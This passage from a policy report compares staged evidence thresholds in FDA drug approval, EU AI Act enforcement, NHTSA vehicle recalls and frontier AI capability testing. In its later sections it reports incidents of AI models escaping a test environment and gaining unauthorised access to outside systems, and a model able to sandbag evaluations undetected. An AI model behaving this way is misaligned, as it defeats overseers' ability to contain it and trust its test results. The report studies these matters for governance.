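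The trial eventually found that 18 of 318 patients on Tazverik, or 5.7%, had developed new blood cancers, while none in the comparison group had. Three of the 18 died. The FDA knew of this risk when it approved the drug but put it at 1.7%. The manufacturer told the agency on 6 March 2026 and took the drug off the market, and the approval formally ended on 22 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026). Patients in the trial took Tazverik with two other lymphoma drugs, so the risk may have been different for sarcoma patients who took it alone. Without a comparison group, though, doctors might have blamed the new cancers on the original disease or earlier treatment for it.

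Both companies cooperated, so neither case tested the FDA's power to force a withdrawal. Both drugs were also approved before the reform. Confirmation usually takes about three years, so evidence from drugs approved under the new rules is only now beginning to show whether starting confirmatory trials earlier produces results sooner.

Confirmatory trials do not always give a clear answer. Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its trials found no reduction in deaths or liver transplants, but a comparison with the records of untreated patients suggested a benefit. In 2024 the FDA refused to grant full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. The following year the FDA found further safety problems, and the manufacturer withdrew Ocaliva at the agency's request. The law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw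 approval when a trial fails to verify a benefit, so an ambiguous result can prolong the provisional period.

### Approvals without a second stage

The FDA may also be raising the first threshold. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo gave up seeking accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the agency indicated that the early data were insufficient (Fidler, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, 2026). In draft guidance from the same year, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints where feasible and treats surrogates as an alternative (Arnold & Porter, *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness*, 2026).

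Yet many drugs now reach patients on surrogate evidence with no confirmatory trial required. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a *JAMA* study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated. In recent years, most approvals that relied on surrogates were regular ones.

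| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Based mainly on tumour response | 10% | 42.6% |
| Based on a trial without a comparison group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Shkabari and colleagues argue that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little, because regular approval lacks the safeguard of a confirmatory trial. Regular approval can be justified. Sixty per cent of the 385 approvals were for new uses of drugs already on the market, which doctors knew a good deal about, and a very large response may be convincing by itself. But the FDA has been relying more often on tumour response, which predicts survival less well than progression-free survival does.

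The study doesn't show that the 2022 reform caused this, since the last period it covers began before the reform. But the new duties give companies another reason to prefer regular approval. A company that gets regular approval based on tumour response can sell the drug without having to show that patients live longer.

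## Staged powers in AI and vehicle safety law

Laws on AI and vehicle safety mostly apply to products that people already use. An authority has to learn of a harm, investigate it, and then decide whether to intervene. The European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate stages, but authorities have barely begun to use them. American vehicle law has fewer stages and a much longer record of use.

### Incident reports in the European Union

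The AI Act became law in 2024, and lawmakers amended it in July 2026. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, along with some products built on them.

Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, including hiring software and systems that triage emergency patients, must report any serious incident. A serious incident is a malfunction or incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

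Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a supplier must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspicion of a causal link is enough and the limit is ten days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people widely. The first report may be incomplete.

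This first threshold is low, which is appropriate if the aim is what the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls an early warning system. But the supplier decides whether the evidence meets the threshold. An event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company that blames the hospital or the employer may conclude that it has nothing to report. NHTSA avoids this problem by using timing instead. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a driver assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact, whether or not the system contributed.

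After reporting, the supplier must investigate and must warn the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This helps preserve evidence for a later review. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures", which can include a recall, a withdrawal from the market or a ban, according to Latham & Watkins. However, the Act refers here to general EU product law, which reserves such measures for serious risks and requires a risk assessment, so a report alone does not justify a recall. A week is also rarely long enough to establish a cause.

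For now, the reporting duty applies to very little. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act, and the reporting duty is in another. But the postponed chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so until they apply, a supplier could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

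In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found no evidence of such reporting in 82.9% of the incidents they considered relevant. This figure doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because the incidents date back to 2020 and come from a database of public reports.

### Measures against a risky system

An authority can also act without an incident report. Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires it to evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. The authority takes "provisional measures", such as a national ban, only if the company fails to do so.

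These measures come much later than the provisional measures in a two-threshold scheme, since the authority has already completed an evaluation, found a violation and given the company a chance to fix it. The next stage does not require stronger evidence. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for practices the Act prohibits outright, the Act treats the measure as justified. The company keeps its right to be heard, but a ban can become settled because neither the Commission nor another member state examined it closely.

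Many countries were slow to set up the authorities that would do this work. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

The July amendments gave the AI Office its own powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation to open an investigation, but it can request information and carry out inspections before that. It can also order a company to keep its data. Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company preliminary findings. The decision can carry fines. If the company offers commitments instead, the Office can make them binding and close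 the case without a finding. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitments or the facts change.

National authorities can refer a case to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. The standard for a referral is unclear, because one new article requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a violation and the next requires only "reason to suspect" one. The four-month limit appears only in the article with the stricter wording. A cautious national authority will therefore gather more evidence before referring a case than the AI Office would need to open the investigation itself.

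### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, a panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission can start the process. One of the panel's main tasks is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets the standard for a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The table shows what the Act and its procedural rules require at each stage.

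| Power | Evidence required | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | The Commission may investigate, but need not |
| Information request | None, if the information is necessary to assess compliance | The developer must answer, and risks a fine for false or incomplete information |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Experts test the model, with access to source code if necessary |
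| Request for safeguards | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk after an evaluation | The developer must reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No specific standard beyond "necessary and appropriate" | The model becomes less available or leaves the market |
| Urgent interim measure | Risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" of a violation | The Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings |

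The early steps closely follow the rule that less burdensome actions should require less evidence. Answering questions places little burden on a developer, so the European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials request information without any suspicion of harm. An evaluation is more intrusive, so the European Commission's *Article 92* allows officials to use one to check compliance only if the information already gathered is insufficient, although they can go straight to testing when investigating a systemic risk. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, including the model's weights, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what they tested.

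The standards for the later steps are less consistent. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the European Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but it sets no such condition for withdrawing or recalling the model. Read literally, it sets the vaguest standard for the most drastic measure. Because EU law generally requires proportionate measures, a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall, but developers can't tell from the Act how strong it must be.

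The urgent interim measure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) comes closest to combining a low first threshold with a severe consequence. The Commission adopted the regulation in July 2026 to set out its procedures. The threshold is a prima facie finding, which means that the evidence points to a violation on first examination, before the developer has had a full opportunity to answer it. The provision sets no expiry date for the measure, which matters more the longer an investigation takes. A developer could also argue that keeping a model off the market needs a clearer basis in the Act, because the articles on which the Commission relied authorise it to arrange evaluations and fining procedures.

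A model can also be dangerous even though its developer has complied with the Act. Such a model would not meet the test for an interim measure, so the Commission would have to use its ordinary powers, which take longer because they normally begin with an evaluation.

### The first use of the EU's powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says its officials prefer to begin with informal technical talks and use formal powers when these fall short. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received a request.

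Two security incidents soon tested these powers. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

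Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its duties mainly concern models on the European market and the OpenAI agent was still in a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. A low threshold for requesting information is of little use if officials don't know an incident has happened.

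Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned on 11 September that officials could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". None of the accounts of these cases describes a formal evaluation, an interim measure or a recall. The AI Office has therefore used the mildest of its formal powers, and nobody yet knows what evidence it would need to use the others.

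### From Autopilot crashes to a recall

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility has reached the second stage, the engineering analysis. An earlier case, about Tesla's older driver assistance system Autopilot, went from a preliminary evaluation to a recall. The dates below are from NHTSA's case files.

| Stage | Dates | Length | Evidence at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 13 August 2021 to 8 June 2022 | 299 days | 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles |
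| Engineering analysis, up to the recall | 8 June 2022 to 12 December 2023 | 552 days | 16 such crashes, and signs of inattentive drivers in many others |
| Query into whether the recall worked | Opened 25 April 2024 | – | 20 crashes after the software update, and NHTSA's early tests of updated cars |

NHTSA investigators first asked why Teslas were hitting stationary fire engines and police cars. They then looked at 106 other crashes and found that in about half, the driver had not responded adequately. This suggested that the problem was less how Autopilot detected obstacles than how it let drivers stop paying attention. NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. It also concluded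 that Tesla combined weaker checks on drivers' attention with fewer limits on use than its competitors did.

A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a defect can include failures caused by foreseeable misuse, provided that there are a significant number of them. That holding would have weakened any argument by Tesla that inattentive drivers were to blame for their own crashes. It also meant that NHTSA did not have to show that Autopilot crashed more often than unassisted drivers. Critics may object that a system could meet the legal test for a defect and still prevent more crashes than it causes. A recall that improves the checks on drivers without removing the system largely avoids this problem.

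Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars through a software update that added warnings and tightened controls. If a manufacturer refuses a recall, NHTSA has to issue an initial decision, hear the company's response and then order the recall, which it may have to defend in court. Companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. In practice, the second threshold is therefore the point at which a company would rather accept a recall than contest it. That point depends on the evidence and on the cost of the remedy, which is much lower for a software update than for replacing parts.

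The case took 851 days from the first investigation to the recall, and both stages exceeded NHTSA's targets. Four months later the agency was asking whether the remedy worked. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part. A mild remedy is easier to agree on but can leave part of the harm in place, so the final measure needs a review too.

### Newer investigations of Tesla and Waymo

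In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD, separate from the one into poor visibility, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Here the first threshold did not depend on injuries, because a car that runs a red light is dangerous even if it hits nothing.

Waymo's driverless taxis have moved through the process faster. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, some involving gates and chains. It closed the investigation 14 months later, after Waymo had carried out two recalls. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December, less than two months later.

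Much of the difference comes from how clear the cause was. In a Tesla, the driver and the software share control, so investigators have to work out which of them failed. A Waymo has no driver, and a video of one passing a school bus that has its stop sign out leaves little to dispute. Waymo had also already begun to install the remedy, a software update. Despite the quick agreement, school officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed five more buses after the company said it had updated the software.

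### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have started to require reports about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, but have given officials much less power to act on those reports. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

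Most of the triggers require harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it results in harm such as injury. Another trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined in the law as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies a single exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

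A report does not allow California to suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports and can pass them to other parts of government. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for violations such as failing to report an incident, making false statements or breaking the developer's own published safety framework. Penalties for breaking the framework give some legal force to a company's promises about dangerous capabilities, but they don't help if the company promised too little.

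New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had voted to forbid the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

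These laws are close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues favour, but they have only the first stage. If a report convinced California officials that a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the developer to withdraw it, find another law that applied, or ask the federal government to step in. That may be acceptable for a slow-moving harm, but it is a serious gap if the weights of a dangerous model have just been stolen.

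### A proposal for international escalation

An AI incident in one country can quickly affect others. Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which incidents governments should handle together. It sorts each incident into one of three groups: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that escalation has to come early enough for governments to contain the harm.

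The procedure applies eight criteria in order. An assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether existing rules exclude the incident, as they often do for military uses. The assessor then immediately escalates any event involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, even before anyone has confirmed a harm. The World Health Organization takes the same approach to smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case.

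For other incidents, the assessor checks whether several events share a cause and should count as one. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of the harm, whether it could spread across borders, whether it would do irreversible damage in other countries, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share. Severe harm that crosses borders leads to escalation, while a near miss that exposes a shared weakness usually leads to an alert.

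Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian network that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
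| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the criteria. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but the assessor must first decide whether AI was involved. Nobody had confirmed that it was, so the procedure discarded the case. That may have been correct, since the accused already knew some toxicology. But evidence about AI's role is often weakest at the start, and when the possible harm is a weapon, the cost rule would justify at least an alert on a modest probability that AI was involved.

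In the deepfake and chatbot cases, a single image or conversation would not have met the standard for severe harm, so the procedure combined them. Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Combining incidents is a sensible way to address a weakness in laws that examine them one at a time. A triage system that harms 3% of patients instead of 1% would also look harmless in most individual reports.

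Even combined, however, neither case reached level 4 in any category, the severity required for escalation. Each reached level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no rule for adding categories together. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this gap but still record both cases as escalated, partly because regulators had treated the harm as severe. The result therefore reflects their judgment as much as their criteria. They chose the incidents and assessed the outcomes themselves, and they note that other assessors might decide differently.

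Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. If chatbots harm a small share of users every week in every country, the conditions for escalation are always met and don't help regulators decide when to act. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would set a normal level for each type of harm and respond to an unusual rise, much as CUSUM does. But the normal level may not be acceptable. If a chatbot was already causing serious harm when monitoring began, a rule triggered only by increases would miss it. Regulators would also need consistent data from several developers, which the current patchwork of incident records does not provide.

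The EU rules depend less on confirmed harm than Gomez and colleagues suggest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers have signed, also asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. But the code is voluntary, and the proposal is right that a developer who sees a theft often can't see what the thieves do next. If developers had to report the theft itself, officials would learn of it while they could still warn other countries. The proposal creates no new power to act on that warning, so each government would have to rely on its own laws.

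## Capability tests as early evidence of danger

Some harms are too severe and too rare for authorities to wait for incident reports. Suppose AI models doubled the rate of major biological attacks, from one every 20 years to one every ten. In Wald's test, each attack would multiply the likelihood ratio by 2, and each passing year would lower it by about 5%. The ratio would take more than 80 years on average to reach 5, and about eight attacks would happen in that time. A decade without attacks would be only weak evidence that the rate hadn't doubled, since the chance of such a decade is 61% at the old rate and 37% at the new one.

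Developers and governments therefore test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they treat a high score as an early sign of danger. The leading companies have written rules that link such results to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must use stronger safeguards. These rules include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

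### From computing power to expert judgment

Thorough testing is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with a cheap filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends training compute as this filter, meaning the total number of operations it takes to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Roughly 5,300 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed could perform that many in ten weeks. A US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

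Compute is a crude guide to danger. Some large models are harmless, and a small model trained on specialised data may be dangerous. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, so a model trained with a quarter of the threshold amount could perform like one well above it. Heim and Koessler still recommend counting only the main run's compute, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much. OpenAI now describes some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, as large frontier training, so that advice may be out of date.

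Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and would base the choice of safeguards mainly on the test results. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as developers could remove any that proved unnecessary. Compute would be the first threshold and the capability tests the second.

The next filter is a set of automated tests marked by software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results from several such tests in biology. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf.

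| Subject of the questions | Human score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | All scored higher, including the much older GPT-4o |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 42% (median expert) | All scored lower, though ChatGPT agent did best |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile), 80% (experts' consensus) | All scored above 63% and none above 80% |

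Whether the models "passed" depends on the test and on whom they are compared with. GPT-4o beat the average person on the virology questions, but OpenAI didn't class any product as High in biological risk until ChatGPT agent, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI evidently didn't regard that test as enough on its own.

A high score can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers or can look them up, a problem known as contamination. In 2026 OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a public cybersecurity benchmark. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 software flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

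Experts can test a system in more depth than a fixed list of questions allows. Staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. If the questions were all equally hard and ChatGPT agent were no better than o3, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually failed, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the two systems differ in biology generally.

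Expert testing can miss abilities too. Partway through SecureBio's testing, ChatGPT agent seemed to change. It stopped running long searches, began answering after about 15 seconds, and scored below the older o3 on the next two sets of questions. A tester who had seen only those results might have concluded that ChatGPT agent was less capable than o3.

Finally, someone has to judge the risk. OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the system that did not refuse harmful requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They expected it to help especially graduate students with laboratory experience, and thought beginners would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have delayed a moderately experienced person by months. No formula turns such opinions into a probability of an attack, which also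 depends on how many people would attempt one and how well society could respond.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The capability threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model reaches this threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. The first threshold for action is therefore very low, because doubt about a model's safety is enough to require the safeguards.

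Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved only modestly. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, though it had not determined that the model did.

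The measure was mild for most users. Separate AI models, called classifiers, began to monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests by mistake, and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The cost rule supports acting on slight evidence here because the classifiers are easy to switch off, whereas nobody can recover weights that a thief has copied and shared.

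Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Its announcement set no date for that decision. In September 2025 the company also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, but that release did not establish whether Opus 4 had needed those protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements could bring a model to the threshold even if each one looked minor. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it.

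Three weeks later OpenAI kept the provisional measure and extended it to the main reasoning version of GPT-5, which it also treated as High without definitive evidence. Companies release models so often that they have little reason to check whether an old one was dangerous. This may not matter much when the safeguard imposes little burden. But unless someone settles the early cases, nobody will learn how often these tests raise false alarms.

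### Astra's "Critical" rating

The assessment of Astra had a second stage. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

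OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating 25 days later. By then, experts had seen the model find new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks, which was more direct evidence than a benchmark score. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

Astra was released even though the danger had been confirmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the rating, because the company had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83%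 of the time. The refusal rate alone would therefore not justify a release, but OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the overall risk should be lower.

In December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own evidence. AISI and a security firm had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier one and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

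| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI said that these results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The results mainly concern the second part of the definition, carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. The results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs were on the same one.

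The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect public use, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Switching them off was the right way to measure what the models can do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both conditions probably made the task too easy.

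Another outside tester, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

AISI published its report almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so it could confirm OpenAI's rating but came too late to inform the release. The tests are also quickly becoming obsolete. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier, easier network, in three of ten attempts. The institute's chief executive said it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. Now that two models succeed every time, the success rate can't show whether the next one is more capable, although time and cost still can.

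### What connects a score to real harm

A capability test is a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a drug trial. A high score leads to harm only if the ability carries over from the test to the real world, someone wants to misuse it (or the model acts without permission), and both the safeguards and the victim's defences fail. A test usually covers only the first of these conditions.

In cybersecurity that link is short, because the flaws Astra found during testing were in real software. OpenAI began reporting some of them to the software's maintainers, but an attacker with the same access could have used them. One test has caused real harm, when the Hugging Face hack happened during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. One incident is little basis for predicting others, and this one shows more about models acting without permission than about criminals using them.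 But it does show that the abilities these tests measure can work outside a simulation.

The AI Security Institute has noted that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that its tests don't penalize models for setting off alerts. A model that succeeds in such a test might be caught early in a real attack on a well-defended target.

Capability tests are weaker evidence of danger in biology. Anthropic describes making biological weapons as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. A model could answer every written question well and still not get a novice past those steps. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but none of the biology evaluations listed for ChatGPT agent had novices do laboratory work. Most scored the model's answers or collected expert opinions.

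The nearest equivalent of a confirmatory trial is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task. It can compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources, such as the internet. This is better evidence than a quiz, but researchers can't let participants build a weapon, so they must use a harmless substitute. The second stage therefore also relies on a surrogate, as it often does when the FDA converts an accelerated approval. Authorities can make the surrogate more realistic, but they can't responsibly wait for the harm itself to occur.

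### Why a low score is weak reassurance

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the conclusion that a model is safe: the testers have thought of every important way it could do harm, any dangerous model could do the test tasks, and the testers have got the model to perform as well as it can.

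A low score on a capability test is stronger evidence of safety when the testers tried harder to get a high one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model fails the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one fails 40% of the time because the testers used poor prompts or tools. A failed test then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers the probability of danger only to about 10%. A pass has a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12, and raises the probability to 75%. If better methods meant that only 5% of dangerous models failed, a failed test would lower the probability to about 1%.

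OpenAI accepts that its evaluations give a lower bound on a model's abilities, since more time, further training or better tools could reveal more. When testing for misuse, testers can partly address this by giving themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a model without safeguards. If the model still fails, a criminal using the public version will probably fail too, at least until someone finds a better method.

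Danger from a model that acts on its own is harder to rule out, because the model might hide its ability. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The test measured what Astra could do under instruction, and in OpenAI's other evaluations it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Still, a monitor that misses deliberate underperformance can't confirm that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

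Testing early versions for warning signs has a similar weakness. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it works only if milder abilities appear before dangerous ones, and early enough for someone to notice and stop. Nobody can yet predict how long that gap will be. If a developer tests only at widely spaced points in training, a model could develop both the milder and the dangerous abilities between tests.

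### Companies as judges of their own models

In all these cases, the company that wanted to release the model had also written the threshold, judged the evidence and chosen the safeguards. A company in that position can interpret doubtful results in its own favour, or change the rules when they become inconvenient. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy then in force contained no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic said that a 2024 revision had replaced the original system. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

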